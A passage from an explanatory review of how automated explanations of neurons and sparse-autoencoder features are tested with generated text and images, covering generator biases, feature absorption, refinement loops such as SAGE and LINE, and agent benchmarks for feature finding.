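The negative controls were easy, because a text written for a random feature is usually about something else. The study did not test whether judges would notice a subtler mismatch, such as an ordinary HTML tag among superscript tags. Both GPT-4.1-mini and the judges had to work out what the examples had in common. If both missed the same condition, the judges would approve a text on which the feature should not activate.

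Judges could easily overlook a difference in the position of the activating word. A language model processes text from left to right, so a feature's activation on a word depends only on that word and those before it. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word that was supposed to activate the feature, and in 1.5% there were none. Most of these texts still activated the feature, but failures were more common among them. Eight features had an interpretability score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues think that early placement may explain three of them. The filter doesn't prevent this problem, because it only shows that a feature can activate with ten tokens of context, and the same feature may fail to activate with two.

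Judges who compare topics may also ignore style. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAE features of Gemma-2-2B, the same model, to tell machine-written text from human text. Some of the most useful features responded to wordy introductions, repetition or formality. A feature that depends on informal writing could therefore fail to activate on a text about the right topic because the text is too formal. This can't be a general problem for Tian and colleagues, since most features activated on most generated texts, but it could explain individual failures.

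### Testing on real text

Testing an explanation on existing text instead of generated cases also rules out the generator as the cause of a failure. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of existing text for each of four concepts and rate how relevant the concept was to each snippet, from 0 to 10. They then checked whether features that Anthropic had earlier linked to these concepts were active anywhere in the relevant snippets. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to test. For the other three (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions), the features were inactive on most relevant snippets. For example, the tourist attraction feature was inactive on a passage about Angkor Wat.

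This test again used descriptions, but no generator. Anthropic concluded that the loose concepts did not describe the features perfectly. A different feature, which responds to the history of tourist attractions, was active in every snippet with a relevance of at least 9. Another was active near the word "brain", often where the brain science feature was inactive. Several features may therefore cover a topic together, in which case one can fail without the SAE having missed the concept.

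### When the feature is at fault

The clearest evidence against features themselves comes from spelling, where the right answer is certain. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that activates on most words beginning with S but not on "short". The model could spell the word, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) detected the initial S, so the information was present even though the feature did not respond to it.

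A second feature, which responds to "short", was active instead. When the team set it to zero, the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of this feature that points in the probe's direction and repeated the test, so the "short" feature was representing the initial S in place of the first feature.

An SAE feature for words that begin with S can stay inactive on "short", which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time, and since "short" always begins with S, one feature can represent both the word and its first letter. The team found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

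It makes sense to attribute a failed test to the description if the missed inputs share a property that someone can name, as with the superscript tags, and to the feature if they don't. Adding an exception, as in "words beginning with S, except 'short'", would make the description fit better, but with enough exceptions, some description will fit any feature. A reader learns very little about the concept from exceptions that have nothing in common except that another feature covers them.

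Features can fail in this way even under ideal conditions. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained five types of SAE on them. They could compare each learned feature directly with the true one, without a description or a generator. None of the five types performed perfectly, even though the data satisfied the assumptions SAEs rely on.

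### Larger SAEs

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often features activate, and it also appeared in seven types of smaller SAE. The filter kept about half the features of the narrower SAEs but only a fifth of those in the widest, so if the excluded features are less reliable, the real decline is steeper. Absorption may be part of the cause, since it is more common in wider SAEs.

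At a given width, sensitivity was higher in SAEs that allow more features to be active at once, but this is not necessarily an improvement. A feature that activated on every text would have a sensitivity of 1. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features in SAEs with more active features miss fewer of the words that start with their letter, but also activate on more words that don't.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found the opposite effect in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input. They measured sensitivity, which is how often a feature stays active when a text is paraphrased. Among features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs in GPT-2, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. Quadrupling the width barely changed the average, which stayed between 0.570 and 0.589. In Gemma-2-9B,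 quadrupling the width with k held at 64 lowered sensitivity slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over each text before applying the SAE, while Tian and colleagues looked at individual tokens, so the two studies measure slightly different things. In the TopK study, features just above the cutoff dropped out after 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. One feature fell from 128th place, the last above the cutoff, to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content. A feature can therefore drop out because others narrowly outrank it, even if the model still represents the concept.

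A paraphrase can also be an unfair test, because some features respond to particular words or grammatical forms and should become inactive when a paraphrase removes those words or forms. Tian and colleagues partly avoid this problem by prompting the generator to preserve any trait that all the examples share, including grammar and formatting.

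## How the generator's biases distort the result

Generating more inputs reduces the effect of a generator's random mistakes, but not of its systematic biases. If an image generator nearly always draws dogs on lawns, a thousand pictures are as misleading as fifty. Such biases can make a good explanation fail the test or a bad one pass.

### Concepts the generator cannot produce

When a generator cannot produce what an explanation describes, the score is usually too low, as with MILAN's labels that could not be drawn and GPT-3.5's spelling errors. Image generators have since improved a lot on simple requests. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) report in *GenOlympiad* that scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks properties such as the colour and number of objects, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models.

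Prompts that combine several requirements are still difficult for image models. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts of three to ten elements each (*UniEvo-VL*, 2026). FLUX.2-dev gets an average score of at least 0.95 on only 150 of them, and Qwen-Image-2512 on 93 (*CAST*, 2026).

Hu and colleagues wrote 801 prompts that are harder still, such as one for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks they could score. Its rate was 41.5% for prompts about written text, 27.8% for scenes that contradict common sense, 17.1% for quantities and 11.2% for perspective and three-dimensional shape. These figures show that a low score is weak evidence against an explanation that depends on an exact count or a spatial relation, but they don't measure what share of explanations a generator can draw, because the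 team chose the prompts for their difficulty.

A generator that ignores part of a prompt can also make a wrong explanation pass. Suppose a unit responds to trophies, and its description is "a team celebrating a defeat". Pictures that match this description would contain no trophy and leave the unit inactive. If the generator instead draws an ordinary victory celebration with a trophy, the unit activates and the description passes.

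More detailed prompts can help. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the share of fully correct pictures rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. But the share fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on perspective and three-dimensional shape. Using a second model to rewrite the prompts made almost no difference overall.

### Typical examples

A picture can fit the prompt and still be a poor test, because most prompts leave many details unspecified. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and cats but no other animals, and its description is "animals". This table uses invented shares to show what happens if the generator mostly draws pets.

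| Kind of animal | Generated pictures | Natural photographs of animals | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 50% | 15% | Yes |
| Cats | 35% | 10% | Yes |
| Other animals | 15% | 75% | No |
| Hit rate | 85% | 25% | |

If none of the controls activates the neuron, the AUC is 0.925 with the generated pictures and 0.625 with the natural ones. The generated pictures would also meet the 80% threshold that Liu and colleagues use. Near misses, such as pictures of plants, would not reveal the mistake, because the neuron stays inactive for them, as the description predicts.

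The size of the error follows from three quantities for each kind of input k. Let g be its share of the generated inputs, w its share of the natural inputs that fit the description, and h the share of that kind that activates the unit. The generated hit rate is then too high by

Σ (gₖ − wₖ) × hₖ

In the example this is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. If a unit responds equally to every kind, the error is zero, no matter how uneven the generator's mix is. If the unit responds more strongly to the atypical kinds, the error is negative and the description scores lower than it should. No single natural mix is correct, since web photographs contain more dogs than a field guide does, so a tester has to decide which inputs the explanation is meant to cover.

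Real generators have such defaults. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated search for biases. The search selected several hypotheses about the coat colours that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image gives cats when the prompt names none, and several about a preference for right-handed actions.

One generator can be more accurate than another and still produce less variety. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, prompted older image models with general words and used a classifier to identify what the images showed. Two scores, each from 0 to 1, measured how often an image fitted the word and how well the images covered the word's subtypes. An open version of unCLIP had the highest score for fit, at 0.352 against 0.329 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its coverage was lower,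 at 0.194 against 0.256.

Generators can often produce the missing cases if the prompt names them. *DIMCIM* (2025) reports that image models easily produce certain uncommon attributes on request but not by default, and that this trade-off becomes evident as models get larger. In one model, the default pictures of bowls and birds largely reflected the mix in its training images. A tester can therefore list the subtypes first and prompt for each one, much as Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words before writing sentences. Weighting each subtype's hit rate by its natural share and adding the results gives the corrected total, which in the example is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The list has to include the unusual cases, though, and a language model asked to list animals may also start with common ones such as dogs and cats.

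### Added companions

Generators also add things that the prompt does not mention. If a unit responds to grass and most generated dogs stand on lawns, the description "dogs" will get a high score. Repeated phrasing can have the same effect. One GPT-2 XL neuron responded to days of the week only after the word "on", so if a generator always writes "on Monday" or "on Friday", the description "days of the week" looks correct.

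An image generator can make unrequested changes to the object itself. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) generated 8,000 pictures of eight everyday objects with five image models, including SDXL, which CoSy uses. Some prompts named only the object, while others also gave the age, gender or ethnicity of its user. Mentioning the user changed how the object looked. In a test of the description "elderly people", a unit could therefore respond to the style of car that the generator associates with old age.

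Companions mostly raise the scores of bad explanations, but they can also lower the scores of good ones. For example, a unit might respond to dogs except when a person is in the picture. If the generator usually adds a person, the explanation "dogs" will score lower than it would on a more varied set of pictures.

### Traces of artificial origin

Generated images can also differ from photographs in ways unrelated to their subject. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, measured such differences for 13 open image models released between 2022 and 2025. They generated 500 images with each model for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt. They then trained a new classifier on each model's images and tested it on real photographs and on further images from the same model. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy for some of the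 image models.

| Source of training images | Real photographs | Pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| SDXL (2023) | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The newer models are clearly worse as sources of training data, although the decline is not perfectly steady. A classifier trained only on their pictures does badly on photographs, even though the pictures are easy to tell apart by class. Classifiers trained on photographs, by contrast, recognise the generated pictures fairly well.

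Part of the reason is low coverage. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated picture close to them in a CLIP model's feature space, and pictures from many of the weaker sources were concentrated in a small part of that space. Newer models tend to centre the main object and show it clearly against a plain or blurred background. This reduces the risk of unintended objects appearing beside it, but leaves out the cluttered scenes and half-hidden objects on which a unit might fail.

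Generated pictures reproduce texture less well than shape. The team trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep a picture's shapes but remove its surface detail, and others that were limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The disadvantage of generated pictures was much smaller with depth maps than with patches. Detailed captions improved the results for shape but hardly changed them for texture.

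The study concerns training data, so its accuracy figures can't be converted into errors in a neuron test, but it suggests two opposite effects. Clear, centred pictures should raise the scores of units that respond to whole objects. A unit that responds to fine texture, such as the grain of fur, may stay inactive because the fur is wrong, in which case a correct description will fail. People checking the pictures probably wouldn't notice, since the cat is still recognisable. This may be another reason CoSy gave lower scores to layers near the input, where units tend to respond to simple patterns.

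Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that models with higher GenEval scores tended to produce worse training data when the prompt was only a class name. Switching from SDXL to a recent model would therefore probably give fewer wrong pictures but less variety among the right ones. Captions of real photographs raised coverage considerably, so longer prompts reduce this trade-off.

Testers can reproduce part of the artificial trace in the controls. Many image models produce a compressed code that a separate network, the decoder, turns into pixels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed real photographs and rebuilt them with such a decoder, which leaves their subject unchanged. Training on photographs rebuilt with the Stable Diffusion 1.5 network lowered accuracy only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but accuracy on fine detail alone fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. If a tester used rebuilt photographs as controls,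 a unit sensitive to this trace would respond to both the controls and the generated images. The generated images would still differ in other ways, such as their centred objects and lack of variety.

In text, the comparable trace is style, such as the wordiness and formality that activate some of the features Kuznetsov and colleagues studied. Controls written by the same model would share that style.

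### Language and culture

Puri and colleagues warn that a language model may treat English as the default. Suppose one feature responds to words for money in English and another to words for money in Polish. The model may describe the first as "money" and the second as "Polish words for money". The first description is too broad, because it omits the feature's restriction to English. If the generator then writes its test cases in English, the description will pass despite this error.

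Puri and colleagues raise this as a limitation but do not measure it. A tester can easily check a single feature by translating the generated sentences and running them again. If the hit rate drops from 0.9 to almost 0, the description should specify English. A smaller drop is harder to interpret, since the translations may be poor or may lose a word that the feature depends on.

Cultural defaults distort the result in the same way as other typical examples. A generator that includes a white dress in every wedding will make "weddings" look like a good description of a unit that responds to white dresses.

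### Biases that several models share

The biases above distort the result most when the models in a test share them. One model may describe a neuron as responding to "animals" because the images that activate it most strongly show dogs and cats, a second may draw only dogs and cats for "animals", and a third may confirm that every picture shows an animal. No model has made an error that the next could catch, so the description passes without being tested on any other animal.

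Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, studied models in the third role. In one example, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond and allows only one small branch behind it. One picture correctly shows the branch behind a cockroach, while another shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. In such pairs, widely used automatic metrics often gave the typical but incorrect picture a higher score, while people's judgments followed the prompt more closely.

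The same project provides some evidence of shared errors. Two vision-language models scored how well generated pictures matched their descriptions, and a trained person scored 900 of the pictures. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.881 with each other, but their average had a correlation of only 0.718 with the person's scores. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because a second person might also have disagreed with the first, but any shared errors make the models' agreement weaker evidence that their scores are correct.

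### A test on monkey neurons

Shared bias is also the main difficulty in a much larger application of the method. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in the macaque visual areas V1, which responds to features such as oriented edges, and V4, which responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture. A "digital twin", a network trained on earlier recordings, predicted how each neuron would respond to the generated images, which were not shown to monkeys. The team kept only neurons that the twin predicted well, 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4.

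For each neuron, the team used the twin to select the 15 most activating photographs out of 1.2 million from ImageNet. Gemini 3.0 Pro summarised captions of these photographs in a description and wrote 15 prompts from it, which Imagen 4.0 turned into pictures. Because the description could not specify exactly where and at what angle a feature should appear, the team rotated, shifted and resized each picture and kept the version with the highest predicted response. A neuron passed if the response to its best picture exceeded a given percentile of its responses to ImageNet.

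The controls were random ImageNet photographs that went through the same search. The table shows the share of neurons that passed.

| Area and threshold | Generated pictures | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If the team had also taken the best of 15 random photographs, about 54% of neurons would have passed the 95th percentile even without the search (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The published 8% to 9% must therefore come from a stricter count, perhaps one photograph per neuron or an average. The result at the 99th percentile is more convincing, because the best of 15 random photographs would pass that threshold for only about 14% of neurons without the search.

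These controls also differ from the test pictures in two ways, since they lack the described content and are real photographs. Imagen pictures without the described content would separate the effects of these differences. The study's closest equivalent is a set of pictures generated from descriptions of what suppresses a neuron. In V4, these pushed 97.6% of the 166 neurons tested below the 5th percentile, so being generated by Imagen is not enough for a picture to activate most V4 neurons. The evidence is weaker for V1, where the figure was 56.6%.

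Lad and colleagues point out that the models in their pipeline share much of their training data. Features common in ImageNet-like pictures are easy for Gemini to describe and for Imagen to draw. The V4 twin is built on a pretrained network, and the photographs for the search also came from ImageNet. Shared bias alone cannot explain the results, because the random photographs went through the same twin. But those photographs also come from ImageNet, so they cannot show whether the descriptions hold for drawings or scientific images. Recordings from real neurons would test the twin's predictions, but they would not address the narrow range of pictures.

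### Checking the generated inputs

The most direct remedy is to check whether each input is valid, and a model can do this fairly well if the question is simple. Hu and colleagues found that one model's answers to easy yes-or-no questions about a picture agreed with people's 94.7% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers raised agreement only to 95.3%. Counts were less reliable, so they had a model draw a box around each object and a program count the boxes. If the boxes were still wrong after several attempts, they left the picture out.

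Checkers can also reject correct pictures. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed pictures that GenEval's original checker had marked as failures and judged some of them correct, including pictures that tested colour, counting and position. Roy and colleagues found that their two-model filter and a person made different decisions about whether to keep a picture in 14% of cases.

Validity checks don't correct a lopsided mix, and they can make it worse. In the earlier invented example of 85 pets and 15 other animals, if a checker accepts all the pets but rejects half of the others because they look unusual, the hit rate for "animals" rises from 0.85 to 0.92. The rejected pictures could have exposed the mistake. It is more useful here to have a person look at the subjects of the misses, because a list of only horses, birds and insects shows what is wrong with the description.

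### Changing the generator

A second generator helps if its habits differ from the first's. Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026), in *CSF*, indirectly tested whether models' habits differ while looking for a way to trace image models to their origins. They gave models vague but unusual prompts, such as "a dangerous urban nocturnal animal", and recorded what kinds of things they drew. The results differed enough between six model families to identify the family of each of the 13 modified versions tested. The estimated probability of the correct family ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, compared with 0.17 for guessing.

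Replacing SDXL with a modified SDXL therefore changes little, at least for unusual prompts. Lee, Koo and Kwak avoided plain prompts such as "an animal" because further training can easily alter a model's response to them. A generator from another family is a better replacement. If a description's score drops sharply with the new generator, at least one of the two sets of pictures is misleading. If the score stays the same, it is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one generator, but both generators may still share a bias, such as drawing mostly dogs.

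### Minimal pairs

Minimal pairs are inputs that differ only in the described content. They are the best way to control for things that tend to appear with that content and for artificial traces left by the generator, because both members of a pair share them. To test whether a unit responds to dogs or to grass, a tester needs four kinds of pictures: a dog on a lawn, a dog on a sofa, an empty lawn and an empty sofa. A unit for dogs should respond to the first two, and a unit for grass to the first and third. The prompt for the third should be "an empty lawn" rather than "a lawn without a dog", since mentioning a dog may make one appear.

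Roy and colleagues produced 45,400 similar pairs. They wrote pairs of descriptions that differed in their subject (an animal, object or person) and in one other detail, had the same generator draw both, and kept a pair only if both pictures passed the two-model filter. The two sides had nearly identical average scores on an automatic measure of image quality, 76.34 and 76.21. A neuron test, however, would need to change only one thing at a time. Separately drawn pictures also differ in many accidental details, so a tester needs either many pairs or an edited copy of the same picture.

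Pairing each text with a copy that has the concept removed does not widen the range of examples the generator produces. Suppose a neuron responds only to pets, and every animal in the generated texts is a pet dog or cat. Removing the animal will always switch the neuron off, so the explanation "animals" will appear correct even though it is too broad.

### Comparing with natural data

Natural inputs have a realistic mix of cases and no traces of artificial generation. Even a small sample of them can expose a large bias. If 85% of generated images of animals activate a neuron but only 5 of 20 randomly chosen photographs of animals do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. For rare concepts, however, even 20 natural examples may be hard to find, and using a model to search for them could reintroduce the bias toward typical cases.

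Using real photographs does not solve the problem of things that often appear together, because real dogs often stand on lawns too. Similarly, a mostly English corpus does not reveal that a feature ignores other languages. A generator has an advantage with these biases because it can produce combinations that are rare in existing data, such as a dog on an ice rink or the same sentence in Polish.

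## Explanations refined on the tests that score them

Some systems use generated inputs to improve an explanation as well as to score it. They propose an explanation, generate inputs from it, read the unit's activations, revise the explanation and repeat. An early example is MAIA, which Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). In MAIA, a model that handles both images and text runs its own experiments on image models, using tools for selecting, generating and editing images.

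Such a loop can refute a bad guess because it can test directly which inputs leave the unit inactive. A model that only reads activating excerpts never sees those inputs. However, if the final test uses the same generator as the loop, it isn't independent, and an explanation fitted to the kinds of cases that generator tends to produce will pass.

### SAGE and the word "can't"

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a loop for SAE features. GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts that activate a feature most and writes four competing explanations. For each explanation, it writes a test text, and the system measures how strongly the text activates the feature. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text. At the end, it merges the accepted explanations into one description.

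Neuronpedia described one feature of the model Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the feature did not activate on either. The final description covers only "can't". If all the starting excerpts contained "can't", reading them more carefully would not have revealed the mistake. Another feature responded to locks in computer code, which stop parts of a program from interfering with one another. It stayed inactive on a sentence about locking a door, so the new description excludes ordinary locks.

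Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on generative and predictive accuracy. For generative accuracy, a sentence written from the description succeeds only if it activates the feature at more than half the feature's maximum activation on the starting excerpts. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on excerpts held back from the loop. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

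| Layer | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Across the twelve layers tested in three models, average generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and average predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. Each layer's figures are imprecise because they come from only ten features, but an average increase of 0.55 in layer 23 means that at least six of the ten features improved.

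Both methods used GPT-5 to write explanations, so a stronger explainer cannot account for the difference. However, the final test may not have been independent of the loop. The paper says that every agent in the loop used GPT-5, but only that "an LLM" writes the final test sentences. If that was also GPT-5, SAGE's descriptions had already been tested over several rounds on sentences from the same model, while Neuronpedia's had not.

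### Choosing the best of several attempts

A refinement loop tries many explanations, so its best score is partly luck, as it is when PRISM picks the best of five descriptions. If five equally good explanations have normally distributed errors in their scores, the highest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* shows how this can complicate a comparison. Its agent refines a description up to four times, then ranks the original and the refined versions on seven measures, largely using prompts the agent wrote. A refined version came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five versions were equally good, one of the four refined versions would come first 80% of the time. Only Claude's result is above that, and it covers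 60 features. In the largest run, with GPT-4o mini and 1,500 features, the original came first 39% of the time, and no single refined version came first more than 18% of the time.

The scores can also be very noisy. Two refined descriptions of one feature had almost the same meaning, that it responds to informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. Yet the test prompts for one description activated the feature 2.24 standard deviations more than the controls did, while those for the other activated it 0.72 standard deviations less. Most of the gap probably comes from the particular prompts the agent wrote.

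Scoring the winner again on new inputs removes this kind of error, though not the generator's systematic biases.

### A search that shares its generator with the benchmark

*LINE* searches for labels that describe neurons in image models. For each neuron, it starts with the five ImageNet class names whose photographs activate the neuron most, plus five random class names. Llama 3.1 8B reads these labels with their scores and proposes a new label. SDXL generates five images of the new label, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, Llama also proposes a summary of the three best labels, and *LINE* selects the label with the highest score.

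For one ResNet50 neuron, the search started with the labels "pool table", which scored 0.88, and "dumbbell", which scored 0.72. Llama's first two proposals, "parallel bars" and "flat surface", scored 0.35 and 0.11, but its third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46 and was chosen. Llama proposed the chosen label for about a quarter of neurons, and the rest were labelled with an ImageNet class name.

The team then scored the labels with CoSy, which also used SDXL. To test the effect of sharing a generator, they repeated the search with FLUX.1 [dev] but kept SDXL for the scoring. AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 on all six networks, from an average of 0.95 to 0.93. The best rival method averaged 0.84, so the shared generator accounts for roughly 0.02 of LINE's 0.11 lead. On MAD, it accounts for about 0.30 of a 0.97 lead. These are probably minimum estimates, because SDXL and FLUX may share some biases.

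An explanation can score poorly even when the search that found it and the benchmark that tests it use the same image generator. In the search, pictures of an "organ" activated one ResNet50 neuron at 3.55, well above the 99th percentile of its responses to ImageNet (2.26), but the same label had an AUC of only 0.52 in CoSy. This may be because the search and the benchmark use differently worded prompts, and "organ" can mean an instrument or a body part.

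As a check without generated pictures, the team correlated activations on real photographs with SigLIP's estimates, as Oikarinen and colleagues did in their crowdsourcing study. The labels for these photographs also come from a model and can be wrong. The table compares LINE with Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), Bai and colleagues' method. It leaves out the two vision transformers, where a bug in DnD's code affected the results. The correlations in the published table are multiplied by ten, so its 0.51 is 0.051 here.

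| Network (training data) | AUC, LINE | AUC, DnD | Correlation, LINE | Correlation, DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
| ResNet18 (Places365) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.057 |

LINE has the higher AUC on all four networks but the lower correlation on the two trained on Places365. All the correlations are very low. For CLIP-Dissect on an ImageNet-trained ResNet50, the LINE team got 0.033, far below the 0.190 in the crowdsourcing study. The absolute values evidently depend on details of the set-up, so the ranking of the methods is more informative.

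The reversal on Places365 could mean that LINE's labels suit SDXL better than they suit the neurons, or that the labels are accurate but too narrow, which lowers the correlation and hardly affects the AUC. Two further results favour the second explanation. Searching with FLUX instead of SDXL left the correlations almost unchanged, at 0.053 and 0.035. Joining the three best labels from the SDXL search raised the correlations to 0.073 and 0.065, above DnD's, so the search had already found much of what the single labels left out.

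The rounds of revision helped more on generated pictures than on photographs. Compared with stopping at the best label on the starting list, the full search had a higher AUC on all six networks but a higher correlation on only three.

### Training on activations

*SAEExplainer* uses the feedback to train the model that writes the explanations. The model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes six candidate explanations for each feature, and a generator writes four short texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. Further training makes the model more likely to write explanations like the best candidate and less likely to write ones like a lower-scoring candidate. A second round repeats this with new candidates from the improved model.

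This score has two weaknesses. One strong activation is enough, so an explanation that works once in four attempts can score as well as one that always works. Like other scores based only on inputs written from the explanation, it also does not penalise an explanation for being too narrow. When the team raised the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the explanations became worse at predicting how the feature affects the model's output. The team thinks selecting for high activation narrows an explanation's meaning.

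The team took some precautions against circularity. They tested the system on 300 features per layer that it had not trained on, and they used different prompts to generate the training and test texts. GPT-5.4-mini generated the test texts. The paper does not name the model that generated the training texts, so it may have been the same one.

Better evidence comes from a test that doesn't need a generator to interpret the explanation. Three people each read explanations of 50 features and, for each feature, chose which of two texts with similar content activated it. One text activated the feature strongly and the other did not activate it at all. With the trained system's explanations, they were right for an average of 43.7 features, compared with 40.7 for Claude's explanations and 31.0 for Neuronpedia's defaults. Guessing would give 25. The trained system's explanations are clearly better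 than the defaults it first learned to imitate, but its lead over Claude's is only three features out of 50.

### Keeping the agent's tests separate

An agent's own tests can mislead it even when nobody uses them for the final score. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* by reversing the usual task. They gave agents a concept, such as the Portuguese language, and asked them to find the best feature for it among 131,072 features of one layer in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents wrote their own test texts, called probes, and saw the resulting activations. The researchers then scored each chosen feature on a fixed set of texts that the agents never saw, including some about the concept, some unrelated to it, and near misses such as English sentences about Portuguese.

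Good probes helped agents reject bad candidates. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that seemed to detect cats, with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about them. But the feature also reached 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting the letters "cat". The agent rejected it and chose a better one.

Other choices failed on the fixed set. Three agents chose features for Portuguese that were inactive on a Portuguese passage about rain but active on an English warranty statement. Sometimes an agent's own probes had already shown the problem. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese after its probes had shown an activation of 3.81 on a Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English translation.

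Most failures were less severe. The best agent averaged 92.9 over 20 concepts, compared with 98.9 for reference features chosen by experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 means that every text about the concept activates the feature more than every control. A separate test set reveals explanations that fit only the agent's own examples, but it may not reveal a bias that the test set's writers share with the agent.

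### Overfitting or a real gain in precision

SAGE improved generative accuracy much more than predictive accuracy. This may be because its descriptions suit the generator, but a real gain in precision would produce the same pattern.

This example uses the "can't" feature again, with invented numbers. From the description "negative contractions", a generator writes ten sentences, and two of them happen to contain "can't". Generative accuracy is 0.2, and it rises to 1 when the description changes to "can't". The simulator is tested on ten held-out excerpts of 64 tokens, each with one "can't", and two of them also contain one other contraction. If it marks every contraction, it makes only two mistakes, and its average correlation is already 0.94. The better description therefore raises generative accuracy by 0.8 but correlation by at most 0.06, although nothing has been fitted to the generator.

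Han and colleagues chose the held-out excerpts by activation, so these rarely reveal that a description is too broad, as with "2000 and 2001". SAGE's gain is probably mostly real. Predictive accuracy also rose in eleven of the twelve layers and stayed level in the other, and the zeros on "won't" and "don't" are measurements that generator bias cannot change. LINE's gain is more mixed, because part of it depends on the shared generator and some of LINE's labels are too narrow.

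A tester can settle the question by scoring the old and new descriptions of the same units on several kinds of input. The table shows the results to expect for each possible reason the new description scored higher in the loop.

| Reason for the higher score | New inputs, same generator | Inputs from an unrelated generator | Natural inputs that fit the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky test inputs | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
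| Description suits the generator | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks |
| Description is more precise | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |

The last column is the most important, and the tester must choose its inputs without looking at the activations. This is easy for the "can't" feature, because a text search can find 100 sentences with "can't" and 100 with other contractions. The feature should activate on nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second. Most descriptions don't specify an exact string, so people would have to judge which inputs fit. The tester should also measure recall on natural inputs. If recall falls, the new description has become more precise by leaving out part of what the unit does.

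Researchers can also test the whole loop on networks whose workings are already known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) does this for circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Its circuits are partly artificial, so researchers can recover the correct explanation, but they are smaller and more regular than many of those in ordinary language models. Published findings about real models are less reliable for checking an agent's explanations, because the agent may remember the findings, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* warns.

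## Activating a feature versus affecting the output

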